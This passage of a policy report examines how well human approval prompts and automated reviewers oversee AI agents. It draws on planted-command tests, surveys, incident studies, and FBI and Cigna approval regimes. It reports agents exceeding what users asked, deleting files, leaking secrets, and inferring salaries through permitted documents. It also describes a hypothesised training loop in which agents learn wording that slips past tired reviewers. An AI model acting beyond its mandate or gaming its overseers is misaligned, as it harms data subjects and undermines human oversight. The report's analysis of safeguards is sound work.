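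Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe commands, but argues that an approval rate this high suggests many users are clicking by reflex. It points out that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents but only 3 per cent of individual requests, so they are evidently able to say no. But programmers also use plans to correct the agent's approach, so many of those rejections may have been about design rather than danger. To measure how many bad requests people catch, researchers need to know which requests were bad, and the easiest way is to plant bad requests themselves.

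### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic ran such a test through a research vendor, which recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a "clearly dangerous" command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the prompt's text changed, so approving it did no damage.

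The testers refused the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6 per cent. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model approves or blocks actions in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. It blocked 800 that testers had approved, and testers refused 6 that it allowed. Both therefore stopped 137 commands, and 110 dangerous commands, about a tenth of the total, would have got past both.

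The testers also refused fewer of the planted commands later in a session, about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts compared with about 17 per cent early on. Each tester saw only one planted command, so these figures compare different people. Anthropic doesn't explain how the researchers chose when each tester would see it. If they chose at random, approval fatigue is a likely explanation. Otherwise, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

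Even early in a session, about five testers in six approved a command that Anthropic considered clearly dangerous. That is hard to dismiss, but the 13.6 per cent figure may not apply to programmers at work. The testers weren't risking their own files, and a command that wipes a disposable test environment isn't very dangerous there. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. Anthropic doesn't list the commands or define "clearly dangerous", so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was, or how many of the commands would have exposed data instead of destroying it. It is also a little unclear who the testers were. They are "professional testers" in the article but "paid developers" in the caption of its chart, which Willison (2026) reproduces.

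The comparison with auto mode lacks a false-alarm rate, which matters because a reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100 per cent and been unusable. Auto mode is probably much better than that. In March, Anthropic tested an earlier version on 10,000 real actions from its own employees' sessions, and it wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of them. But that version also let through 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic conceded at the time that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who was already reviewing every action carefully.

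Anthropic has a clear interest in the result. It published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default, and in the same article it advertises that business customers who adopt the mode complete about 25 per cent more code changes. An agent that doesn't wait for approval can also run for longer, which uses more of what Anthropic sells. Willison readily believes that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but he wants more independent confirmation of the company's claims about prompt injection. An independent repeat of the test on human reviewers would be just as useful.

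Anthropic's data from real use are weaker evidence. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Among manually approved sessions, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of auto mode sessions. But users chose the mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make manual approval look worse.

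### What programmers say about their own attention

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports how software practitioners handle permission requests, based on interviews with 18 people who use AI agents and a later survey of 115. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skim them, and 20.6 per cent said they approve by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

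A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests began to look alike. Older research on browser security warnings similarly found that people pay less attention to a warning after seeing it repeatedly. Salerno and colleagues think a third is probably an underestimate because respondents were judging themselves. They recruited respondents through professional contacts and social media, so the sample may also overrepresent people in the profession with strong views about permissions.

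The survey is more useful on what makes people look closely. About 77 per cent said they take more care over requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. By contrast, 98.1 per cent were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds. Yet 61.7 per cent said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. A request to copy the customer table is read-only but involves sensitive data, so many of these people might approve it if the prompt used the term "read-only", as CodeBuddy's backup prompt did, and refuse it if the prompt mentioned sensitive data.

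The survey also gives a reason to be cautious about Anthropic's experiment. About 82 per cent of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and Anthropic's testers were working in one.

### Approvals over seven months

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined what reviewers did rather than asking them about their habits. It used records from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and where AI agents now submit changes for people to review. The sample was 11,429 reviews made over seven months by 400 people, who had each reviewed at least ten such changes. Yu and colleagues split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half. Approvals rose from 30.1 per cent in the earlier halves to 36.8 per cent in the later ones.

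Reviewers also made fewer comments on particular lines of code. The average number fell by 22 per cent between the first and last tenths of the reviews, ranked by the reviewer's experience. Approval of changes written by people declined in the same projects, so the reviewers had not become more lenient about everything.

Yu and colleagues think that habituation explains this better than justified trust does. They argue that reviewers whose trust was well founded would approve more changes but inspect them as closely as before. The argument is not very convincing, because they measured inspection by counting comments, and reviewers have less to comment on when the code is better. They acknowledge that they did not measure code quality directly and that the agents received updates during the period. A rising approval rate therefore has the same problem as a high one, since it may mean that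 reviewers are catching fewer bad requests or that they are receiving fewer.

The GitHub reviewers approved about a third of what they saw, while Claude Code's users approved nearly everything. The reviewers were deciding what should enter a shared project, and they could leave a comment without approving or asking for changes, so the gap doesn't mean they were many times more careful. A regulator comparing two companies' approval rates would first have to check that their reviewers were answering the same kind of question.

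### No prompt, or an uninformative one

An agent can also do damage because nobody was asked to approve an action, or because the approval prompt didn't show what the action would do. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) separated these two failures in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. They collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files on people's computers. The reports dated from February 2024 to March 2026, and most were bug reports on GitHub. The researchers analysed 100 by hand, had an agent label all 290, and reviewed its labels.

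Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of those, the software approved the agent's actions automatically, for example because the user had turned on a mode that never prompts for approval. In 31, the user received a prompt that didn't reveal the action's effect. Six reports must have involved both, since the figures add up to 111.

The 80 reports contain no evidence about whether people read approval prompts. They show that some users will turn the prompts off and accept the risk, which Zhong and colleagues attribute to the hundreds of prompts a single session can produce. A retailer could prevent this by making it impossible for employees to disable the approval requirement on its database.

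In the other 31 reports, closer reading might not have helped. In one, the prompt was a request to run a short command, "python3 setup.py". This is a common way to install software, but approving it let the computer run whatever code the script contained. The refund query has the same problem if its prompt leaves out the number of customers.

The study can't show how often approval fails, because people rarely file a bug report after refusing a bad command and can't report a leak they haven't noticed. Among the confirmed incidents and demonstrated attacks, 83 per cent involved overwriting or deleting files, and 17 per cent involved leaking secrets. Most users noticed the harm immediately. In 8 per cent of cases where the researchers could tell, the user never noticed. Those cases typically involved stolen credentials and are known only because security researchers reported them. Excessive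 reading is therefore probably more common than public complaints suggest.

### Requests to read private data

The experiment closest to bulk retrieval is Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. Yan recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and spending. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the day's goals and 7 went beyond them. Of the 113 people in the final sample, 34 had to allow or refuse each action, and they didn't need to understand code because the prompts were in plain language.

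The 34 people blocked 59.6 per cent of the actions that went beyond the task and allowed 94.1 per cent of the necessary ones. Two of the excessive actions read private data, and each was approved by 12 people. The table also covers a second group, who had set their own rules beforehand and saw a prompt only if their rule for that kind of action was "ask".

| Action beyond the task | Approvals by people asked about every action | Approvals by people whose own rule was "ask" |
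|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 30 of 34 | 31 of 31 |
| Add travel insurance for $12 | 12 of 34 | 19 of 31 |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 12 of 34 | 17 of 29 |
| Read recent bank transactions | 12 of 34 | 15 of 23 |
| Read private messages | 12 of 34 | 17 of 23 |
| Buy an airport lounge pass for $25 | 11 of 34 | 19 of 31 |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 7 of 34 | 15 of 31 |

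People who were asked about every action approved reading private messages as often as they approved buying a $12 insurance policy. They were much more suspicious of the public post, perhaps because it was obvious who would see it. A third of them approved an unnecessary read, a far better result than the 86 per cent of Anthropic's testers who approved a dangerous command. But they answered only 18 prompts, spending about eight seconds on each, and more than a third of the prompts asked for something excessive, so they had good reason to stay alert.

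Their answers also show that an approval rate is a poor measure of how well people catch excessive requests. Over the whole day, they approved about 73 per cent of prompts. If only one prompt in a hundred had been excessive and they had behaved the same way, they would have approved about 94 per cent, close to the figure Anthropic published in March, and still caught six in ten of the excessive requests. In practice, they would probably have been less alert with so few excessive requests to find.

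The second group did worse. Its 35 members chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, one of which was access to private information. None of the day's goals required that access, so choosing "never" would not have blocked any of them, but only 10 people chose it and 23 chose "ask". When the prompts arrived, most of the 23 approved. Some had earlier said that the assistant should never do what it was now requesting. Across all the kinds of action, people received 56 prompts for things they had said the assistant should never do, and they approved 24.

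Yan cautions that the two columns aren't directly comparable, because people who chose "never" don't appear in the second. The experiment suggests that "ask me first" is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. The participants may not have realised this, since both groups reported feeling highly in control. The experiment doesn't prove that setting rules makes people careless.

A person who wants to protect data also has to recognise which data an agent doesn't need. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* reports a study in which 203 people decided what a simulated personal assistant could share with other software. A quarter of the permission questions included data that the task didn't require. Participants agreed to share this data about 78 per cent of the time when they wrongly believed it was necessary, and about 38 per cent of the time when they realised it wasn't. They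 agreed this often even though each question carried a warning that the assistant might collect too much.

The manager running the refund query may likewise believe that her agent needs all 40,000 records because it asked for them, and she wouldn't learn from a general warning about excessive collection that counts would be enough. The researchers asked about types of data, such as passport details, and not about quantities, so the experiment can't show whether a large number on the screen would have made people more careful.

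People can also overlook a disclosure in text they have in front of them. In *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (2024), 48 per cent of participants preferred an agent's reply that leaked more private information than the alternative, or considered the two equally good.

Reviewers whose job is to judge data requests can do better. *ReLEAF* (2026) describes a pilot in which reviewers approved 29 of 40 requests to analyse research data and rejected 11. Some of the rejected requests lacked a proper project description. Others risked disclosing individuals' data by asking for the highest or lowest value in a set, which may belong to one identifiable person, or for a scatter plot, which can show a dot for each person. These reasons are better evidence that the reviewers examined the requests than the approval rate of 72.5 per cent. But the pilot was small, the requests came from people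 rather than agents, and nobody planted a bad request to see whether the reviewers would miss it.

### From code to customer records

Most of this evidence concerns coding agents, whose users may face dozens or hundreds of prompts a day. A gate for bulk retrieval should interrupt people much less often. Under the retailer's cumulative limit, ordinary order lookups would pass, and the manager might receive two requests a month. She wouldn't be tired from answering 50 earlier requests, so the 17 per cent refusal rate from early in Anthropic's sessions is a fairer comparison than the 5 per cent from later. Even 17 per cent would be a poor result for a safeguard that protects 40,000 people.

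Making requests rare helps only if the manager sees them as unusual. She may be answering prompts from her email assistant and her calendar all morning, and the database request could look like another of these. If every large request in the past year was legitimate, she may also have stopped expecting a bad one.

The harm is also harder to see. A programmer can often recognise a dangerous command, such as one that deletes a folder, from its text. The refund query contains nothing alarming, and a nearly identical query might be justified if the retailer had to warn customers about a faulty battery. The manager has to compare the data with the purpose, which takes more thought than recognising a dangerous command.

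The manager would also get less feedback. A programmer who approves a bad deletion usually finds out quickly and may be more careful next time. If the manager approves an excessive read, her chart of refunds appears and nothing seems wrong, so she could approve such reads for years without learning that they were mistakes.

Yan's participants were deciding about bank records and messages that, in the simulation, were their own, whereas the manager would be deciding about her customers' records. She also wants the answer the agent has promised. She would probably be less protective than the participants were, but none of these experiments tested that.

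The coding figures also include few decisions about reading files. By default, Claude Code asks before running commands or changing files, and in auto mode the agent can read and search files without going through the automated reviewer. That reviewer would check a database query made through an outside tool but not the opening of a spreadsheet with the same 40,000 customers.

The retailer could test its own reviewers by planting requests, as Anthropic did. Its security team might occasionally send a manager a request for 60,000 customers' addresses to answer a question that needs none, and release no data either way. It should also plant some reasonable requests, since otherwise a manager who refused everything would get a perfect score. Because large reads are rare, the results would be imprecise. If managers refused 12 of 20 unreasonable requests in a year, their true refusal rate could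 plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 81 per cent. The retailer would still learn much more from this test than from an approval rate of 97 per cent.

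## What happened when organisations required approval at scale?

Experiments on individual users can't show what happens when an organisation requires approval for years, but two cases that didn't involve AI agents offer some evidence. Since 2021, the FBI has required a lawyer's approval before staff run large batches of searches through intercepted communications, and its searches for Americans have fallen by more than 99 per cent. At the US health insurer Cigna, doctors had to approve software's proposals to refuse payment, and reportedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

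### The FBI's batch searches

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each person. This includes their communications with Americans. FBI staff can search the bureau's share of the collection by name, phone number or email address. Each search must aim to find foreign intelligence, rest on specific facts suggesting that it will, and avoid retrieving unnecessary information. A good reviewer would check the refund query for much the same things.

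The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) gives the fullest account of how FBI staff followed these rules. Many violations came from batch jobs, in which an employee ran a long list of search terms under a single justification, so one bad decision could produce thousands of improper searches. In one case, staff searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, and in another, for people arrested during the protests of summer 2020. The government found more than 278,000 improper searches in its own checks, according to a summary of a surveillance court opinion by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

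In 2018, according to Lawfare, officials considered a proposal that would have required an FBI lawyer to approve certain batch queries before staff could look at the results. The court instead focused on making staff document their reasons, which the Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, dismissed as "just more record-keeping".

In June 2021, the FBI began requiring a lawyer's approval for any batch of 100 or more searches. People could have avoided this by running 99 searches at a time, though the DOJ Office of the Inspector General doesn't report that anyone did. In September 2023, the FBI removed the threshold, so every batch needed approval. Congress wrote the rule into law in April 2024, in the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act. The act also requires a lawyer or supervisor to approve every individual search for an American, unless the search could help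 avert a threat of death or serious injury. So far, the FBI has let only lawyers give that approval.

### A fall of more than 99 per cent

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence publishes a yearly estimate of the FBI's searches for information about Americans. Each year in the table runs from December to November.

| Year | Searches for Americans | What the FBI changed |
|---|---|---|
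| 2019–20 | 852,894 | Created an internal audit office |
| 2020–21 | 2,964,643 | Lawyers approve large batches; searches leave out Section 702 data by default; staff write reasons in their own words |
| 2021–22 | 119,383 | New training; extra approval for searches about politicians, journalists and religious groups |
| 2022–23 | 57,094 | Penalties for repeated careless searches; lawyers approve every batch |
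| 2023–24 | 5,518 | Lawyers approve every search for an American |

The 2020–21 figure exaggerates the fall. According to *FBI Warrantless Searches of US Persons under FISA Over Reported* (2022), about 1.9 million of the search terms were in batches related to potential victims of a foreign hacking campaign, and the Justice Department found those searches proper. Without them, the total would have been about 1.06 million, and the next year's drop would have been 89 per cent instead of 96.

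Most of that drop probably had more to do with a changed default than with lawyers. Until the summer of 2021, the FBI's systems included Section 702 data in a search unless the employee opted out, and many employees didn't realise they were searching it. The FBI then made employees opt in. The surveillance court called this the "only apparent explanation" for an early fall in the numbers. The retailer could easily do the same by leaving customer records out of its agents' searches unless a person selects them.

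The number of batches is a better measure of the approval rule's effect, but the Justice Department's published count starts in March 2022, nine months after the rule took effect. FBI staff ran 170 approved batches in the first 12 months of that count, 45 in the next 12 and 23 in the 12 after that. FBI witnesses attributed the decline at least partly to the approval rule. But in September 2023, when the FBI extended the rule to every batch, it also removed Section 702 data from the system in which staff had been running large batches. Staff ran only one batch in the next three months, and either change could explain that.

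### Did the lawyers catch bad searches?

The failure rate is better evidence of how well the remaining searches were reviewed than the fall in volume. Among the searches that Justice Department lawyers checked, the share that broke the legal standard fell from about 9.4 per cent in 2021 to 3.1 per cent in 2022, and to less than 1 per cent in the year after the 2024 act. It's unclear how much of this improvement came from the approvers. Training may have made employees better at choosing searches, and the paperwork may have led them to drop doubtful ones before a lawyer saw them.

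Batch searches improved most. Auditors found tens of thousands of improper searches from batches run between 2019 and 2021, and only two after September 2023. But there were only 29 batches from then until May 2025, so the lawyers had few chances to make a mistake.

In the year after the act, auditors examined 9,089 searches for Americans, including repeat searches, and found that 68 broke the legal standard. Of these, 37 contained typing errors and 13 were too broad, usually because the employee left out a limit that the lawyer had approved. Most of the failures therefore arose after approval, when someone typed the search into the system. A gate that runs its own stored copy of the approved query would prevent such errors. The other 18 searches lacked a sufficient factual basis, a fault that approvers are meant to catch. Staff also ran 49 searches without the required approval, almost half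 of them in the first two months.

The FBI's deputy director must approve the most sensitive searches, such as those about elected officials and journalists. Paul Abbate, who held the post until January 2025, told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that he had examined each request in detail, asked whether a less intrusive method would work, and declined several. Another witness remembered "two or three" refusals. The FBI couldn't confirm the number of refusals because it records only the requests that the deputy director approves.

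The inspector general's office recommended recording the refusals too. The FBI replied that this would take extra resources without protecting anyone's privacy, and the office answered that a spreadsheet would be enough. The office was right, because without a record of the refusals nobody can calculate an override rate or judge whether the deputy director refused the right requests.

Abbate's question about less intrusive methods is the one that would have helped most with the refund query. Answering it also takes time, and witnesses said some sensitive requests went unanswered for weeks or months.

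### Searches that bypassed the lawyers

In August 2024, Justice Department lawyers noticed a filter in the FBI's main search system that listed the people who had communicated with a surveillance target. An employee could select a name to see that person's messages. The lawyers concluded that each selection was a separate search, but the system hadn't required approval or a reason for the selections, or recorded them. The count of 5,518 therefore leaves out an unknown number of searches. The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025 and later restored it with the usual prompts.

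Search filters were still a problem in March 2026, when the surveillance court objected to filters that let analysts retrieve Americans' messages without the required approvals, according to a WIRED report quoted in Drudge Retort's *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans*. The government had not published the ruling by the autumn.

Employees could also skip the lawyers' approval by mistake, because they label their own searches and the label determines whether a search needs approval. Auditors checked 10,667 searches that staff had labelled as not concerning Americans and found that 64 did. Staff had run 57 of those without approval. An agent that labelled its own queries could make the same mistake thousands of times a day, so the retailer's server should classify each query itself.

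### Section 702 in 2026

Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026. KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) explains that collection continues because a court authorises it a year at a time, and existing authorisations legally remain valid after a lapse. According to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, the current orders run until 17 March 2027. In April, the House passed a renewal that would require FBI lawyers, instead of supervisors, to approve searches for Americans, but the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking it up.

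Much of the dispute is about whether a colleague can be an adequate check. CDT's *Internal Procedures Will Not Fix FISA 702* (2023), an issue brief from a civil liberties group, argues in its title that they can't solve the problem. Many critics want the FBI to get a warrant from a judge. AP's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) reports that officials say a warrant is legally unnecessary and would be too cumbersome. The recent failure rates suggest that internal lawyers can be useful when outsiders check their work, but don't show that the lawyers would stay careful if the checking stopped.

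### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) described Cigna's process in the ProPublica article *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. Software compared each claim with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If the test or treatment wasn't on the list, a company doctor could sign off the refusal in a batch, without opening the patient's file. Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

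The doctors would have spent about 100 hours on those claims, an average of 1.2 seconds each. Spending three minutes on each would have taken 15,000 hours. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors' signatures added almost nothing to the software's decisions. The average doesn't show how many refusals were wrong, since software can match codes correctly without a doctor's help.

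Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that the process speeds up payment for common, fairly cheap tests and treatments, and that the review happens after treatment, so nobody is denied care. This is a fair response to the charge that the process keeps patients from their doctors, although a patient may still have to pay the bill. It is weaker on the complaint about the signatures, because if the check is simple enough for software, Cigna could have said openly that software was making the decision instead of having a doctor sign it.

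Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025, the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

Some states have since passed laws on who may refuse a claim. Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, only a doctor or other qualified health professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary, and an insurer's software must take account of the patient's individual circumstances. Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, is closer to the Cigna case because it requires a medical director to review each such refusal individually, use independent medical judgment, and not rely solely on a recommendation from another source.

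The Arizona law rules out signing 50 refusals with one click. It is harder to enforce against a doctor who opens each file for five seconds, because there is little record of whether the doctor used independent judgment. A regulator would need to know how long the doctor spent on each case and check a sample of the files. A rule that required "individual human review" of agents' bulk reads would have the same weakness.

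### How many reviewers would a company need?

Suppose, for illustration, that a company has 200 agents and each makes 15 bulk requests a day, for a total of 3,000. At three minutes each, reviewing them would take 150 hours, enough to occupy about 19 people for eight hours without a break. At ten seconds each, one person could review them in just over eight hours. At Cigna's reported pace of about 1.2 seconds each, one person would need an hour.

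The company could truthfully say in each case that a person approves every bulk read. If it hired five reviewers because it could afford only five, they would have 48 seconds per request, though nobody would have decided that this was enough time to judge whether an agent needed 40,000 customers' records.

Uneven demand makes this worse. If half of the requests arrived between nine and ten in the morning, reviewing them would take 75 hours of work, or about four hours even with 19 reviewers. People who needed figures for noon meetings would be asking for them before the queue was cleared. Approving requests is the quickest way to shorten the queue, because a refusal needs an explanation and often leads to a second request.

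The company can also reduce the number of requests. If narrower permissions and better thresholds cut them from 3,000 a day to 150, one reviewer could spend three minutes on each. At three minutes each, reviewing the FBI's searches from 2020–21 would have kept about 74 lawyers busy full-time for a year, while reviewing those from 2023–24 would have taken one lawyer about seven weeks.

The main difference between the two cases is probably how much effort each request takes. An FBI employee who wants to search for an American has to fill in a form and write down the facts that justify the search. Cigna's software could propose another refusal with almost no effort. AI agents are more like Cigna's software in this respect, and they can also write a fluent justification for every request. A company that wants the FBI's result should therefore make the person who gave the agent its task write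 the reason.

### Blame and lost skill

Reviewers also respond to whether they face consequences for mistakes. Since July 2024, FBI lawyers and supervisors have faced possible consequences for approving an improper search, and the Justice Department has been auditing every search that staff label as concerning an American. At Cigna, a wrong refusal would probably be discovered only if the patient appealed, and Cigna reportedly expected about 5 per cent of patients to do so. The retailer's manager is more like Cigna's doctors, because nobody is likely to notice if she approves too much.

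*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee software used in government decisions. Green argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies call for, and that the policies therefore make flawed software look acceptable. They also let agencies and vendors shift blame to the employee at the end of the process. Green wants institutions to first justify using the software at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works.

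Green was writing about decisions such as who gets bail or benefits, but the argument applies well to the reviewer with 48 seconds. If she approves a harmful export, the log will contain her name but not the names of the people who gave 200 agents broad access and hired five reviewers. The FBI's record partly answers Green, since it suggests that people can do this work when they have time, training and auditors, though few companies are likely to spend as much on it.

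One FBI field office requires a lawyer to approve every Section 702 search, including those that don't concern Americans. Its employees told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that they appreciated the "top cover", meaning that a lawyer had agreed in advance and would share any blame. But the employee and the lawyer may each rely on the other. In one case, an employee's form correctly marked seven searches as needing the deputy director's approval. The lawyer approved the form without reminding the employee to get that approval, and the employee ran the searches without asking the deputy director.

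Reviewers can also lose the knowledge they need. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies to agents a 1983 observation about automation by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. As machines take over a task, people get less practice at it, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. At the retailer, an analyst who writes database queries every week would see at once that the refund question needs only counts. After two years of agents writing all the queries, the retailer may have nobody left who would notice this.

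The evidence for this is suggestive. Mitchell and colleagues draw on research into automation, people's own accounts of losing concentration, and early findings of lower brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. None of this evidence is about people who approve data requests. Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks the person to authorise an action partway through a plan they have to keep track of.

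The suggested remedies mostly concern staffing. Reviewers should regularly do the underlying work without AI, take breaks and rotate between tasks. Nobody should review a request if they benefit from its approval, so the manager could not be the only approver of her own query. The remedies also include testing reviewers with planted errors.

### Training agents on careless approvals

Poor review could also make the agents worse. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which a tired reviewer approves requests quickly because they sound reasonable. The developer treats those approvals as a sign of success and trains the next version of the agent on them. The new version produces more of what gets approved, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, so reviewers find even less to question.

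The developer doesn't have to intend any of this. Suppose an agent sometimes described the same refund query as "retrieve 40,000 customers' names, addresses and call notes" and sometimes as "analyse refund feedback". If managers approved the second wording more often, training on their approvals would favour it.

So far, the loop is a plausible hypothesis, and Mitchell and colleagues don't report an experiment that shows it in deployed agents. It also depends on approvals being used in training, so a company could ask its vendor whether they are. If the gate writes each request's description from the database's own figures, the agent has much less opportunity to learn more persuasive wording.

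### Deterrence and records

Defenders of approval can reply that it is useful even when the approver isn't very attentive, because people ask for less when they need permission. Justice Department lawyers believe, and the department's Office of the Inspector General agrees, that having to write a justification probably reduced improper searches by making employees think about the legal standard first. A manager who had to write one sentence on why she needed 40,000 addresses might well realise that she didn't need that many.

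Deterrence can also stop useful requests. Several FBI and Justice Department witnesses were very worried that employees had stopped running searches they should run and might miss a threat. They blamed the paperwork, repeated audits and fear of punishment, which some staff called "FISA jail". None of the employees interviewed who run searches said they were reluctant themselves, and nobody has analysed the cause of the decline in searches. As with blocked requests, the harm would usually be small for a retailer but could be serious for a hospital.

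Approval also leaves a record of who agreed to a request and why, which an ordinary access log lacks. Written reasons helped the Justice Department's auditors judge whether FBI searches were proper. When no reason was recorded, auditors had to ask employees why they had run searches weeks or months earlier, and some couldn't remember.

The time of each decision can be just as revealing. Internal documents showed how quickly Cigna's doctors signed refusals, and without such figures the company could have kept saying that a doctor reviewed each one.

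## Should a rule require human approval or something else?

To protect the retailer's 40,000 customers, a regulator could require a person to approve the refund query, require a technical limit that needs no reviewer, or set a standard of protection and let the retailer choose how to meet it. Approval is most useful for requests that nobody foresaw. For the refund query, narrower access or a system that returns only totals would probably protect customers better.

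### The case for asking a person

Supporters of approval argue that a person can judge whether a purpose justifies a read, and that access rules can't. Anthropic (2026), in its response to a US government consultation on agent security, gives the example of an agent that is barred from the human resources system but works out employees' salaries from budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage. The access rules don't stop it because it has permission to open each of these documents. A manager who saw a plan to estimate her colleagues' pay would know at once that something was wrong. She would be much less likely to notice if she approved the documents one at a time.

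The refund query has a good purpose, but the approver has to judge whether that purpose requires names and addresses. That takes knowledge of the database as well as of refunds, so this argument favours sending the request to someone who knows the data.

Supporters of human approval also want a person to be responsible for each retrieval. Recording the approver's name helps a company investigate and may make the approver more careful. But customers gain little if the approver had neither the time nor the knowledge to refuse, and the company remains responsible under the GDPR no matter who approved the retrieval.

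The best argument for human approval is that nobody can undo a disclosure, so a safeguard has to work beforehand. A fixed limit, such as 1,000 records, also works beforehand, but approval allows exceptions. If a retailer learns that a battery it sold might catch fire, it needs all the buyers' addresses that afternoon, and an approver can release them without waiting for an engineer to change the limit.

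The ICO has given this position some support. Its October view that added friction may be necessary concerned transparency, not bulk reads. But its earlier report on agents suggested that companies consider requiring human approval before an agent accesses personal information, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection*. This directly covers reading data, whereas Singapore's examples mostly concern changing it. Taken literally, the suggestion would also require approval for every order lookup, which would make the customer-service agent impractical.

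### What the companies told the US government

NIST opened the consultation on 8 January 2026 with its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report that respondents widely agreed that agents pose new security threats, that these threats are holding back adoption, and that established cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting.

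Microsoft argued that agents should escalate only higher-impact or uncertain actions to human reviewers, and cited an approvals feature in Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents. Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both described approval fatigue as a core weakness of confirmation prompts.

Anthropic also argues that if a person has to approve every action, much of the efficiency is lost and she "might as well do the task directly". It would rather have people set the direction, review the results and step in when something goes wrong.

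All three companies sell agents, and interruptions make agents harder to sell. They are probably right about fatigue, though, since the experiments on programmers support the claim. But fatigue is an argument against requiring approval for everything. Very little efficiency is lost if the manager receives two requests a month while her agent does thousands of lookups without asking. Reviewing results is a poor substitute for approving bulk retrieval, because a finished chart of refunds doesn't show that the agent copied 40,000 addresses to make it.

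Microsoft's test could cover the refund query if "impact" includes disclosure. If it means only changes to systems, the query would go ahead without approval. The word "uncertain" wouldn't bring the query under the test either, because an agent can be quite sure its query will work.

Anthropic adds that market incentives broadly favour security, because large companies and regulated industries want data controls before they use agents for sensitive work. That is plausible for a company's own secrets but less convincing for the retailer's customers. They didn't choose the agent and may never learn that it read their records, so they would benefit more from a rule than from market incentives.

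### Narrower access and totals

Narrower access would stop the refund query without relying on a manager's review. If the customer-service agent could open only the record of the customer it was talking to, its request for 40,000 records would fail. In its advice on OpenClaw, IMDA warns against creating one "all-powerful" agent and recommends several agents with narrow rules. The retailer could set up a separate analysis agent that can read refund dates and product codes but not names.

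IMDA reports that, by default, the drug company MSD allows agents built into another company's software to work only within that vendor's system. A similar limit at the retailer would prevent a marketing platform's agent from pulling in the customer database, but the database vendor's own agent could still read all of it.

Narrow access doesn't prevent misuse within the permitted area. An agent that may read every call note can read them all for a bad reason. Narrow access also causes delays whenever someone asks an unforeseen question, because an administrator must approve or refuse wider access. The administrator probably has more time and knowledge than a manager answering a prompt on her screen, but the wider access may stay in place for years after the question has been answered.

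A system that returns only totals would answer most of the manager's question without releasing a name. She might learn that refunds for one model of torch doubled in March, but she would need the call notes to find out why. Data masking could help by replacing names and addresses in the notes with placeholders. The ICO's earlier report suggests masking too, according to Inside Privacy, but software can miss a name in the middle of a note. Totals for small groups can also reveal individuals' data. The main drawback is that someone has to build and maintain the reports, which is probably much less work than reviewing exports for years.

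### Rate limits and delayed release

A limit on customers per hour would slow the refund query, but a limit on tool calls wouldn't, because the query is a single call. At 500 customers an hour, the agent would need 80 hours to read 40,000 records. If the system raises an alert and someone responds, the security team could stop the agent before it read most of the data. Without an alert, the limit only delays the disclosure by a little over three days. The limit also slows legitimate work, and a retailer may need a much higher one in December than in June.

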